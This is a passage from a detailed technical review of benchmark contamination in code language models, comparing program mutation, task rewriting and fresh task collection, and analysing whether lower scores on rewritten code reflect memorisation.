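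They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish what it trained on. They used a 1% sample of the text from its initial training and all of the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes in total. For code, they looked for duplicates of problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 468 programming-contest problems from CodeForces. An embedding model turned every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists. A language model then judged whether the closest candidates for each problem were duplicates, and a stronger one rechecked the pairs it had accepted.

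Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest candidates, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. For example, one MBPP task is to flatten a nested list. The published solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the duplicate in Olmo's data calls itself on each inner list.

A problem counts as duplicated if the judge accepts any one of its 100 candidates, so occasional mistakes by the judge could inflate these figures. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs. It also missed real duplicates, including 30.4% of those in which a CodeForces problem was a special case of the training item. Checking only the closest candidate reduces the risk of a false match, and it found duplicates for about 90% of MBPP problems and 28% of CodeForces problems. The MBPP result is therefore solid, but the CodeForces result depends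 much more on searching all 100 candidates.

The judge compared tasks and ignored solutions, which led to at least one odd match. An MBPP problem asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a C-style function that multiplies by `(4/3)`. Integer division in C drops the remainder, so `4/3` is 1 and the function returns the wrong volume, which means that memorizing it would not help a model on the test.

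Standard filters removed very few of the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced filters that several developers had described and ran them on the confirmed pairs. The most effective one, GPT-4's 50-character search, caught about 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. They also found that at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Olmo's developers had reported a score, appeared word for word in one of Olmo's training sets. The developers have since corrected this.

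Few of the duplicates looked like the output of a mutation tool. In a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs, 42.9% had different problem statements that called for the same algorithm, and in another 22.6% the training item was a more general version of the test item. Only 19.3% were paraphrases in the same language. One MBPP problem, for instance, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any contiguous part of a list of numbers. The two problems are the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1.

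That second problem is a standard exercise in programming courses. A student who had practised it and then recognised it in the binary string would deserve credit for the answer, so many of these items count as contamination only in a broad sense. A refresh would not change this, because renaming the variables doesn't make the task less common.

### Training on half of a benchmark

To test what models gain from duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original items from both. A gain on the "seen" half alone would mean the model had learned about particular items. If scores also rose on the "unseen" half but not on related benchmarks, the researchers call the result shallow generalisation, because the model has improved on this benchmark without improving much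 at the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The clearest case was a set of 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that require several steps of reasoning. Olmo initially scored 66.0%. Training on exact copies of half the mysteries raised its score to 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the unseen half, and training on rewritten mysteries had almost the same effect. Because the model improved almost as much on stories it never saw, its gain can't depend on the wording of any one story, so refreshing the benchmark would remove none of it.

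It is less certain that the improvement was shallow. Olmo's accuracy on True Detective, a related benchmark, did not rise, but it was 28%, close to the 24% expected from guessing. A moderate improvement in reasoning may not raise scores on a test that hard. Training on the texts in Olmo's data most similar to the mysteries didn't help either, but the researchers had found nothing in that data that resembled a MuSR problem.

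The MBPP results are more relevant to mutation because the items involve code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, along with scores on HumanEval, the related benchmark.

| Fine-tuned on | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4 (both halves) | 46.4 (both halves) | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
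| Similar texts that were not duplicates | 48.8 (both halves) | 48.8 (both halves) | 53.1 |

Exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half. Unlike in the murder mysteries, most of the gain on the seen half came from knowledge of particular problems. Semantic duplicates raised the score by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half, a difference of 1.5 points. Seeing a rewritten problem apparently gave the model little help specific to the original. This partly favours mutation, because it suggests that knowledge of a particular programming problem does not carry over easily between versions.

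The 1.5-point difference may be an underestimate. According to the first version of the paper, the unseen half was easier, and the model scored about 6% higher on it before any training. If that means six percentage points, the model started at roughly 43.4% on the seen half and 49.4% on the unseen half. Training on semantic duplicates then added 11.7 points on the seen half and 4.2 on the unseen half, a difference of 7.5 points. The same correction raises the difference for exact copies from 14.2 to 20.2 points. On these figures, the advantage on seen problems from training on rewritten versions was a little over a third of the advantage from training on exact copies. Each half has fewer than 130 test problems, so none of these numbers is precise.

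Some of the gains may also reflect real improvement in Python. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than they raised the score on either half of MBPP in the table. Exact copies lowered the HumanEval score by about six points. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the solutions for the semantic duplicates, with a comment above every line, so they may have been good training examples for Python in general. Improvement of that kind would not fit the paper's own definition of shallow generalisation.

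The results on ZebraLogic gave mutation more support. In one set of rewritten puzzles, the researchers replaced the categories, such as colours with shapes, and shuffled the clues, much like renaming and reordering in a program. After training on these puzzles, Olmo solved 36.0% of the seen originals, down slightly from 36.9%, while training on exact copies raised its score to 48.4%. But when the researchers also paraphrased the puzzles, the score fell to 28.0%, so training on rewritten puzzles may have harmed the model and hidden some of what it learned.

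Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to test a realistic amount of contamination. They estimated that each MBPP problem had about four duplicates per 10,000 training texts, so they put four rewritten versions of each of 125 murder mysteries into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than the same models trained on clean data. After five passes, the duplicates made no significant difference to Olmo's score.

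The rate is realistic for simple Python exercises, but Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of the murder mysteries in Olmo's training data. Ten passes is also much more repetition than in a model's initial training, where most texts appear once or a few times. The experiment shows that a small share of rewritten items can raise a score, but the increase would probably be smaller in ordinary training.

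### How mechanical variants differ from these duplicates

Mutation tools make smaller changes than those in these duplicates, and a mutated program still solves the problem the same way. For the MBPP duplicates, Claude paraphrased each task five times and wrote five new solutions, with instructions to use a different approach each time. The researchers rejected any solution whose text was too similar to the others.

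A mechanical variant is therefore much closer to its original than these duplicates were, so a model trained on the original might recognise it more easily, and more of the gain could carry over than the MBPP results suggest. But Claude's solutions included comments explaining each step, which may have raised the MBPP results by teaching the model things that bare code would not.

Another difference is that Spiesberger and colleagues trained on rewritten items and tested on the originals, while a refresh tests models on rewritten items after they have trained on the originals. Carry-over may not be equal in both directions. A model that has seen five solutions to a problem is more likely to learn what they have in common, whereas one that has seen the same text many times can memorise it.

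For code, the relevant evidence comes from the tests by Guan and colleagues and in *RustMizan*, which fine-tune models on original programs and test them on variants. The split-half design would make such tests more informative. Researchers could fine-tune a model on the original programs from one half of a benchmark and test it on variants of both halves. Any gain on the unseen half would reflect general practice with that kind of task, and any additional gain on the seen half would show that knowledge of particular programs had survived the rewriting.

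## The case for changing the task as well as the code

Mutation keeps the original answers correct, so a model can still score by recalling them. Some researchers therefore prefer to change the question, because a model that recalls the old answer is then marked wrong, however it recognised the item. This matters most if a model has learned a program's logic and not just its text, which *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* calls functional memorisation.

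### A small change with a new answer

Take the function that counts pairs adding up to 10, which returns 2 for [4, 6, 5, 5]. Small changes to the constants have these effects:

| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Target changed from 10 to 11 | 2 |
| Target changed from 10 to 12 | 0 |
| First number changed from 4 to 5 | 3 |

The answer stays at 2 with a target of 11, because the 6 pairs with each of the 5s, so a model that had memorised "2" would still be right. Changing the list to [5, 6, 5, 5] and keeping the original target raises the answer to 3, because any two of the three 5s make a pair. A tool that changes constants therefore has to run the new program to get the new answer, and should check that it differs from the old one.

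### Letting the program supply the answer

Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, apply this idea to whole projects. Their benchmark, RepoReason, uses the unit tests of seven open-source Python projects of 1,200 to 776,000 lines. Each assertion in a unit test compares a result with the value the developers expect. RepoReason hides that value, and an agent has to work it out. The agent can search and read the project's files but cannot run anything.

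Since the original tests are public, a model may already know the values. GPT-5.2 therefore rewrites each test, renaming variables and restructuring the code as well as changing constants and inputs. It also replaces every assertion with a command that prints the result. For the pair-counting function, the assertion that `pairs([4, 6, 5, 5])` equals 2 might become:

```
print(f"DEBUG_RESULT: {pairs([5, 6, 5, 5])}")
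```

The tool runs this line, records the 3 that it prints, and has a language model write a new assertion with 3 as the expected value. No model has to predict the answer, so a model's arithmetic mistake cannot end up in the ground truth.

A real example comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The original test solves 2 sin *x* − cos *x* = 0. Dividing by cos *x* gives tan *x* = 1/2, so the expected answer is atan(1/2). The rewritten test solves 3 sin *x* − 2 cos *x* = 0, and the answer becomes atan(2/3). The published answer is now wrong, so a model has to apply the method to pass.

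RepoReason accepts a rewritten test only if it meets three conditions:

- The code runs without errors within three minutes and prints at least one value.
- The new assertions pass when the tool runs the finished test.
- The test still makes the same calls to the project's functions as the original did.

The third condition is meant to keep the difficulty the same, but it does so only roughly. Adding up `range(1000)` uses the same calls as adding up `range(10)` but is much more work to trace by hand. The conditions also don't require the new answer to differ from the old one. For example, one published question asks how many items a two-item cache holds after the test adds two. Replacing those items with different ones would leave the answer at 2.

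Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models that Li, Su and Lyu tested, answering 67.0% of 2,492 questions correctly, and Qwen3-Coder did worst, with 50.6%. On the questions that GPT-5.2 had labelled hard, Claude's accuracy was 47.4%. GPT-5.2 itself came third with 56.9%, so helping to write the questions gave it no obvious advantage.

To measure the effect of the rewriting, the team also ran DeepSeek-V3.1 on the original tests. Its score fell 12.2 points, from 73.2% on the original tests to 61.0% on the rewritten ones. They report a "memorization rate" of 10.7%, defined as the share of questions the model answered correctly in the original version and wrongly in the new one. These figures can't both come from the same questions, because the fall in the score equals that share minus the share of questions that went from wrong to right, so it can't be larger than 10.7 points.

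Even if the figure were correct, it would be hard to use as evidence for changing answers, because the tool also changed the wording of the tests. Renaming and restructuring might have caused part of the fall. The rewriting also leaves the projects unchanged, so a model that knows SymPy well keeps that advantage.

### The same program in a new story

*DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, ICML 2025) changes the task less radically. It is designed for benchmarks like HumanEval, which state their tasks in prose. It gives the problem a new context but keeps the reference solution and the tests, so the new description may have little in common with the original.

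The system gives a language model four roles, including scenario proposer, context generator and prompt rewriter. The scenario proposer suggests settings such as banking or healthcare. The context generator picks one and gives each input a meaning that fits it. Because Python programs often don't declare their input types, the system infers them from the values in the tests. The prompt rewriter then rewrites the original description to fit the new setting.

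The validator uses the model to check whether the new description keeps the core idea and facts of the old one, and whether the original solution still solves the new problem. If either check fails, the process starts again. Chen, Pusarla and Ray also had people check the problems.

In one example, the original task is to split a string into words at commas or spaces. In the new version, the reader is developing a recommendation system that analyses a user's posts, and the function must work "while preserving each distinct word". A careful reader could take that phrase to mean that repeated words should appear only once, but the original solution keeps the repeats. The researchers acknowledge that some of their problems contain excess information that may confuse readers.

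They tested the method on models that they had contaminated by fine-tuning them on the benchmark. A problem counted as solved if at least one of three attempts was correct. On the original wording, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 solved 35% of the problems before fine-tuning and 88% after. When each attempt used a different new version of the problem, it solved 31% before and 24% after. Contamination thus gave the model no apparent advantage on the new versions, but fine-tuning had probably damaged its general ability, which could have hidden a small gain.

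This result counts against the strong claim that a memorised answer stops working only when the correct answer changes. The reference solution stayed the same, but the contaminated models still failed to use it in the new setting. The best combination of operators in Guan and colleagues' fine-tuning test had a similar effect.

### Rewording a task and changing it

*Memorize or Generalize?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares changing a task's wording with changing the task itself. It uses GPT-4o to make three variants of each task in MBPP-Plus, an edition of MBPP with more thorough tests. One variant paraphrases the description, and another scrambles its spelling and capitals. The third, called code rewriting, changes the solution's logic and then edits the description to match, so it is the only one that changes the correct answer.

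In one example, the original function converts a number to binary, so 8 becomes "1000". The rewritten function returns the binary digits in reverse order, so 8 becomes "0001". The descriptions are almost identical, but a model that reproduces the familiar solution fails the new task.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 226 original tasks and tested it on all the variants. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and their memorisation score.

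| Passes through the training data | Original | Paraphrased | Scrambled | Changed logic | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 47.3 | 44.2 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 56.6 | 36.7 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 0.428 |
| 60 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 84.1 | 42.9 | 0.544 |

After 20 passes, the model had gained 20.8 points on the originals, 18.6 on the paraphrases (about 89% as much), and nothing on the tasks with changed logic. This is the section's best evidence for changing the answer, because it compares both kinds of edit on the same tasks and the same contaminated model.

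The model increasingly answered the changed tasks with programs that resembled the old solutions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the syntax trees of its answers with those of the old and new reference solutions. Over the first 20 passes, similarity to the old solutions rose from 0.157 to 0.499, while similarity to the new ones hardly moved, from 0.230 to 0.234.

The memorisation score combines both kinds of evidence. Write *d₁*, *d₂* and *d₃* for the drops in accuracy, as fractions, from the original tasks to the three variants. Write *s*(old) and *s*(new) for the similarity of the answers on the changed tasks to the old and new solutions. The score is

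(*d₁* + *d₂* + *d₃*) / 3 + max(0, *s*(old) − *s*(new)).

After 20 passes, the drops are 0.394 for changed logic, 0.084 for scrambling and 0.009 for paraphrasing, which average 0.162. Adding the difference in similarity, 0.265, gives a total of about 0.43.

Sensitivity to typing errors can also raise this score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the team had not contaminated, scored 0.016, entirely because of the scrambled descriptions. It did slightly better on the other two variants than on the originals, which suggests that the changed tasks were not much harder in general. This makes the 17-point drop that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B showed before any fine-tuning more suspicious. *DyCodeEval* independently flagged the same Qwen model as possibly contaminated because its scores on the original problems were unusually high relative to its scores on the new versions.

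A later version of the study covers 378 MBPP+ tasks and 1,140 from BigCodeBench, which uses library functions more heavily. It replaces the score with a simpler index, the relative drop in accuracy on changed tasks multiplied by the similarity of the model's answers to the old solutions. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, changing the logic of MBPP+ tasks lowered accuracy by an average of 11.8% of its original value, while rewording alone did not lower it. On BigCodeBench, the average losses were 45.9% from changed logic and 5.4% from rewording. Nobody had deliberately contaminated these models, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues caution that the losses may partly reflect general difficulty adapting to modified tasks.

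Their first experiment also showed that changed answers can penalise a contaminated model too heavily. After ten passes over the originals, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 36.7% of the changed tasks, down from 44.2% beforehand. Familiarity with the old solutions may have misled it on some problems that it could previously solve. Its score would then underestimate its ability on unfamiliar code.

### Templates and newly collected tasks

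People can also write the variations themselves. For example, the HumanEval task of adding the numbers from 1 to n could become a template in which the function adds the even, odd or all numbers, starting from 1, 2 or 3. That gives nine combinations, and one reference solution that takes the two choices as parameters can produce the answers for all of them. But someone has to design each template and its solution, and a model trained on enough versions may learn the whole family.

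PPM, an earlier system that Chen, Pusarla and Ray compare with their own *DyCodeEval*, creates new problems by combining hand-defined operators. Its descriptions stay close to the originals, with an average BLEU similarity of 69 on HumanEval, compared with 17 for *DyCodeEval*.

The most thorough change is to collect new tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, which had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, all based on issues reported since January 2024, with monthly updates planned. The hardest part is setting up a working copy of each project as it was when someone reported the issue. An agent does this by reading the installation instructions, trying commands and running the tests. When it installs packages, a filter hides every version released after that date, because newer versions often break old code.

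*SWE-rebench*, which supplied the control tasks for SchrodingerRepo, also automates task collection and flags any result on tasks older than the model's release. In the original study, an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of tasks from March and April 2025. Contamination may explain part of this gap, but the new tasks also came from different projects and had not gone through the same human screening.

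Automation doesn't make fresh tasks plentiful or reliable. The *SWE-rebench* pipeline started from about 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 tasks. It found a working installation method for at least one task in only 31% of the projects. A fine-tuned model then rated each task's quality, and its ratings of test soundness matched human labels in 67% of cases. *LiveBench* (2024), a broader benchmark that includes coding, replaces about a sixth of its questions at each update and needs work and computing resources every month.

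### The price of a new question

Changing the question may also change its difficulty. In the later version of their study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues had people compare the old and new tasks. The reviewers rated 91% of MBPP+ pairs as similar in difficulty, but only 79% of BigCodeBench pairs. Among the rest, about as many new tasks were easier as were harder, so the average difficulty may have changed little. RepoReason offers a more objective check by measuring how many lines of code, executed steps and independent inputs each answer depends on. Comparing these measures before and after rewriting would show whether the new questions require more work.

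The answers can also be wrong. When Chen, Pusarla and Ray inspected a sample of their problems, 95% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent with the originals, compared with 83% of those from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. At those rates, a new version of HumanEval's 164 problems would contain about eight faulty problems if Sonnet generated it and 28 if Haiku did. Running a reference program to get the answers avoids calculation errors, but it cannot show whether the program matches the problem description.

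Changing the task also makes results harder to compare item by item. A sound mutation keeps the original's answer, but when the answer changes, a model that solves the original and fails the new version may never have been able to solve the new question. Sun and colleagues found a similar trade-off in prose benchmarks, where the four strategies that changed the question increased resistance to contamination but reduced fidelity.

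Newly collected tasks are not paired with the old ones, so chance matters more. Suppose a model with a 50% success rate is tested on two editions of 100 unrelated tasks each. Each score has a standard error of five points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about seven. A gap of that size could easily appear without any change in difficulty or contamination.

### The reply from those who prefer mutation

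Guan and colleagues' behaviour-preserving approach also works for tasks where running the code cannot supply a new answer. Running a program shows what it does, which is enough if the question is what it returns. But for a repair task, the evaluator needs to know what the program should do.

Suppose a function is meant to return the largest number in a list but never looks at the last element. Given [3, 8, 9], it returns 8 instead of 9. An evaluator could use the repaired reference program to generate new tests, but a model that had memorised the repair would pass those as well. To make the memorised repair wrong, the evaluator would have to change the function's purpose or plant a different bug. The benchmark would then no longer consist of bugs that real programmers had made, which is much of the reason for using collections like Defects4J.

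Supporters of mutation can also point to the results of Guan and colleagues and *DyCodeEval*, which suggest that a different answer isn't always necessary. The paraphrasing results of Chen, Zhang and colleagues are a weaker objection to program mutation than they first appear, because those models were given a description, not the code that a mutation tool would rewrite.

For output prediction, evaluators could combine the two methods by testing a contaminated model and a clean one on each function in four forms: the original code with the original input, rewritten code with the original input, the original code with a new input, and rewritten code with a new input. If the contaminated model kept its advantage on rewritten code but lost it on new inputs, it would have memorised answers that stay correct after mutation. If rewriting alone removed the advantage, evaluators could keep the original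 answers and wouldn't need to check new ones.

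## Whether a lower score on rewritten code shows memorisation

Most evaluators have no copy of the model trained without the benchmark to compare with. If a model solves, say, 60% of the original programs and 50% of the variants, they have to decide what caused the ten-point drop.

### Six possible causes

A model may score lower on rewritten code because it memorised some answers in training and failed to match the rewritten programs to them. But the drop can have other causes. New names remove hints that would help even a reader who had never seen the program. A rewritten program may also take more steps to work through, or be unlike anything a programmer would write. The mutation tool may have changed what the program does, so that correct answers are marked wrong. The difference between the two scores may also be due to chance.

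These causes predict different patterns:

| Cause | Where losses should be largest | Would a clean model lose points too? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost recall | On programs the model saw most often in training | No |
| Lost helpful names | After renaming, especially with meaningless names | Yes |
| Added work | After edits that add steps, and for weaker models | Yes |
| Unnatural code | After edits that no programmer would make | Yes |
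| Broken equivalence | On the same faulty variants for every model | Yes |
| Chance | Nowhere in particular, with about as many gains as losses | As often as it gains them |

A lower score can have several causes at once. Even without them, comparing scores can be misleading if the variants cover only some of the original programs, as in the score tables of Guan and colleagues.

### Text similarity and score loss

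If scores fall because models can no longer recall the original code, edits that replace more of the text should generally lower scores more. Guan and colleagues published the figures needed to check this. They used BLEU, a metric from machine translation, to measure how much each operator changes the text.

BLEU counts how many of the variant's runs of one, two, three and four tokens also occur in the original. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, then

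BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼,

where b is 1 unless the variant is shorter than the original, in which case it is a penalty below 1. Take this line from the pair-counting function, with each name, number and symbol as one token:

```
if nums[i] + nums[j] == 10:
```

Replacing `10` with `17 - 7` lengthens the line from 13 tokens to 15. The original line contains 12 of the 15 single tokens, 10 of the 14 pairs, 9 of the 13 triples and 8 of the 12 runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of 72. Renaming the three variables instead keeps the line at 13 tokens but breaks up most runs of two or more tokens. The original then contains 9 of the 13 single tokens, 4 of the 12 pairs, 2 of the 11 triples and 1 of the 10 runs of four, and the BLEU score is 25.

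The next table sets BLEU on CRUXEval beside the average loss for the seven models that had training in following instructions.

| Operator | BLEU similarity to the original | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random names | 41 | 2.0 |
| Numbered names | 43 | 1.7 |
| Loop conversion | 44 | 7.0 |
| Always-true condition | 56 | 2.4 |
| Constant unfolding | 70 | 18.5 |

Constant unfolding changed the text least but lowered the score by far the most, by 18 points. Some of that loss may come from the choice of programs, since the operator applies only to functions that contain numbers, but the choice would have to account for nearly all of the loss for the prediction to hold.

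The extra work that rewritten code requires explains the lower scores much better. In a loop that contains `pos += 66 + -65`, the model has to do the sum on every pass. Guan and colleagues also told the models to output only the assertion, so they could not write down intermediate steps. If a model got 3% of such sums wrong, it would answer correctly on a program that required ten of them only 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% as often as before. DeepSeek V3 kept a similar share of its score, 71%. Models that can write out their reasoning would probably lose less.

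Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though. A model that translates Python into Java can just copy `17 - 7` into the new program, but constant unfolding still lowered the same seven models' scores by an average of 16.6 points on CodeNet, 15.1 on Avatar and 10.6 on TransCoder. It was again the most damaging operator on all three.

One of the published translations suggests why. The original program, from Avatar, takes remainders after division by 998244353. Python and Java can give different remainders for negative numbers (−7 % 3 is 2 in Python and −1 in Java). DeepSeek V3's translation of the original handled this difference correctly, but its translation of the variant did not. The variant contained thirteen sums, including 79 + 998244274 in place of 998244353. The added clutter may have caused the error. Another possible cause is the loss of 998244353 itself, which is common in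 programming contests and so is a strong clue to what kind of program this is, whether or not the model has seen this particular one. BLEU treats that number like any other token, so a rewrite that changes BLEU only slightly can still remove the one thing a model would recognise.

The small losses from renaming are no easier to interpret, because the models may not have memorised the functions, or may have memorised them and recognised them under new names. Gheyi and colleagues tested whether models can spot faulty rewrites, and found that the models' verdicts stayed largely the same when the researchers rewrote the programs. They present this as evidence of robustness and explicitly not as evidence against memorisation.

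### Should variants look natural?

Guan and colleagues left naturalness out on purpose. They argue that it has no accepted measure, that scores based on a language model's probabilities favour whatever the model trained on, and that a model wrote CRUXEval's functions anyway. They care whether a model can work out what code does, however odd the code looks.

This is a reasonable defence of the variants as a test of understanding, but it doesn't show that a lower score reflects memorisation. A model may do badly on `66 + -65` simply because such code was rare in its training data. Strangeness alone is not enough to cause a large fall, since random names like `QxL` are just as strange and lower the score by only two points. But an evaluator who wants to attribute a fall to lost recall would do better to avoid strange code.

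For their study of program repair, De Koning and colleagues chose nine operators from an earlier study in which people had judged how natural the results looked. Three of them rename functions, parameters and local variables, using synonyms or acronyms suggested by GPT-4o mini. The others turn `for` loops into `while` loops, reverse an `if` and its `else`, nest an `else if` inside an `else`, swap the two sides of an equality test or of a comparison such as `a > b`, and write `i++` as `i += 1`. Their tool, CodeCocoon, applied each operator wherever it could.

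### Old bugs and newer bugs

The team used two sets of real Java bugs: Defects4J, whose projects are old and well known, and GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from January to October 2023. They limited both sets to bugs within one function and tested seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

Each model received the faulty function, its documentation, one failing test and the resulting error message, and was told to find the cause before suggesting a repair. It got ten separate prompts for the original function and ten for the variant. The three commercial models gave five repairs per prompt, and the four open models gave one. A prompt succeeded if at least one repair passed all of the project's tests.

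The results cover only bugs that the model repaired at least once in their original form. Success rates are in per cent.

| Benchmark | Model | Bugs | Original | Rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3 | 72.4 | −4.9 |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9 | 61.9 | −4.0 |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2 | 51.4 | −5.8 |
| Defects4J | Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4 | 36.1 | −8.3 |
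| Defects4J | Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1 | 19.1 | −16.0 |
| Defects4J | Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6 | 18.7 | −6.9 |
| Defects4J | StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9 | 6.1 | −7.8 |
| GitBug-Java | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1 | 68.4 | +0.3 |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6 | 52.4 | +1.8 |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o mini | 15 | 55.3 | 46.7 | −8.7 |

All seven drops in score on Defects4J are statistically significant, but none of the changes on GitBug-Java are. Results for some individual bugs changed completely. For example, Claude repaired one bug from Jsoup, a library for reading web pages, in all ten attempts on the original code and in none on the variant.

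This seems to indicate lost recall, since added difficulty alone should have lowered the scores on both sets. But the comparison has several weaknesses, one of which makes scores appear to fall when they haven't.

### Counting only the bugs a model had solved

If a model repairs a bug 10% of the time, it succeeds at least once in ten prompts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. The bug counts only if the model succeeds at least once on the original code, so the average success rate among the cases that count is 0.10 / 0.65, or about 15%. Ten more prompts on the same code would average 10%, so the model would seem to lose five points without any rewrite. Bugs that the model repairs only after the rewrite do not count, which hides some of the gains.

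For a bug with true success rate p, the expected size of this false loss is

p(1 − p)¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰).

This bias is close to ten points when success is very rare and practically zero at p = 0.5, so it matters most for weak models. It may explain most of StarCoder2's drop. If the model's 36 bugs all had the same true success rate, that rate would have to be about 7.6% to produce the reported average of 13.9%. A second run on the originals would then have averaged 7.6%, compared with 6.1% for the variants. The assumption of equal rates is fairly plausible because it also reproduces the reported spread between bugs. Llama lost 16 points, which is more than this bias can produce, so at least six of those points must have another cause.

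*Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair* (de Koning, 2025), a master's thesis that came out before the paper, used a fairer rule for excluding bugs. It analyses 401 Defects4J bugs, leaving out only those on which each of the three commercial models either always failed or always succeeded in both versions. Under that rule, GPT-4o lost 2.5 points, GPT-4o mini lost 3.1 and Claude lost 4.1.

Comparing the two sets of figures gives an estimate of the bias. GPT-4o's loss is equivalent to 14 bugs in the paper (4.01% of 349) and ten in the thesis (2.5% of 401). If both analyses use the same runs, the selection rule created the difference, which is 28% of the fall reported in the paper. The same calculation gives 23% for GPT-4o mini and 18% for Claude. After removing this bias, all three models' scores still fall, but by less than the paper reports.

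### How much the newer bugs can tell

The evidence for no drop on GitBug-Java comes from 37 bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o mini. With ten prompts per version, the published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about 2.5 points for Claude and about four for each GPT model. A true loss of four points for GPT-4o, the size of its loss on Defects4J, could easily have gone unnoticed. Claude's result is somewhat more informative, since a loss of five points would equal two standard errors. GPT-4o mini lost more on the newer bugs in GitBug-Java than on the older ones in Defects4J.

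The set is also narrow. In the version de Koning analysed, 23 of the 35 usable bugs came from one project, the GPS-tracking system Traccar.

The bugs in GitBug-Java are not clearly new to the models either. De Koning and colleagues say in their introduction that the bugs are later than the models' training data. But in their results they say that this data ends in October 2023 for the GPT models and about November 2023 for Claude, which they note closely matches the period the bugs come from. By those dates, the models could have trained on most of the fixes. The fixes are certainly less famous than those in Defects4J, and the training data probably contains fewer copies of them, so GitBug-Java is less contaminated than Defects4J, though still not clean.

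### Testing the other explanations

The Defects4J results can still help to rule out some causes, most easily chance. De Koning tested each bug separately for the three commercial models and found 18 significant falls and four significant gains, whereas chance would have produced about as many falls as gains.

Faulty variants, on which even a correct repair fails the tests, are harder to exclude. If between 5% and 10% of variants were faulty, that would be enough to produce the falls in the thesis. The hand check of CodeCocoon's output found no errors in 30 functions, but if 5% of variants were faulty, a sample of 30 would still contain no faulty ones about one time in five. Comparing the models gives better evidence against this explanation, because every model should fail on a faulty variant, and only one bug showed a significant fall for more than one model.

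Added work or unfamiliar style could explain much of the remaining drop. Relative to their original scores, Claude and GPT-4o lost about 6%, GPT-4o mini 10%, Gemma 19%, Mistral 27% and Llama 46%. Larger models generally memorise more, so losing recall should have hurt them most, but the strongest models lost least. They did have five tries per prompt, which would have reduced the loss. For Claude and GPT-4o, the operator most consistently linked to lower scores was nesting `else if`, which adds a level of structure to track. Renaming alone rarely lowered scores, except for Gemma.

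### Larger falls on familiar code

The study's strongest argument for lost recall is the link between larger falls in score and low negative log-likelihood, a sign of familiar text. De Koning and colleagues measured this link in the four open models with the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A positive value here means that scores fell more on more familiar code.

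The correlations, which cover only the more familiar half of the bugs, were 0.30 for Gemma, 0.17 for Llama, 0.22 for Mistral and 0.40 for StarCoder2 (not significant). Only Gemma's would remain significant after correcting for four tests, and it was also the only significant one in de Koning's thesis. At the unfamiliar end, the falls in score grew again for every model except Llama. De Koning and colleagues attribute this to models being uncertain about strange code and therefore easily misled. That is a sensible reading, and it implies that rewriting lowers scores for reasons other than lost recall.

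The original success rate on a bug also limits how far the score can fall after rewriting. If a model always repairs a bug, its score can fall by 100 percentage points, but if it succeeds once in ten tries, the score can fall by only ten. The falls were indeed largest on the bugs that models repaired most often. If familiar bugs tend to be easier, they will show larger falls even if rewriting affects all code alike. One could compare familiar and unfamiliar bugs with the same original success rate, but this might hide some real memorisation, since a bug may be easy because the model has memorised the fix.

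What a model writes about a bug can reveal more than its score. De Koning examined Lang-43, a bug in a widely used Apache library. When the faulty function reaches an escaped quotation mark, it copies the mark but does not move on to the next character, so it keeps copying the same mark until memory runs out. The fix is a single line, `next(pos);`.

Claude repaired the original in seven of ten attempts, although it attributed the bug to the wrong part of the function in all ten. In six of the ten, it also added a line in the correct part that moved the position forward, without explaining it. On the variant, it changed the correct part only once and never repaired the bug.

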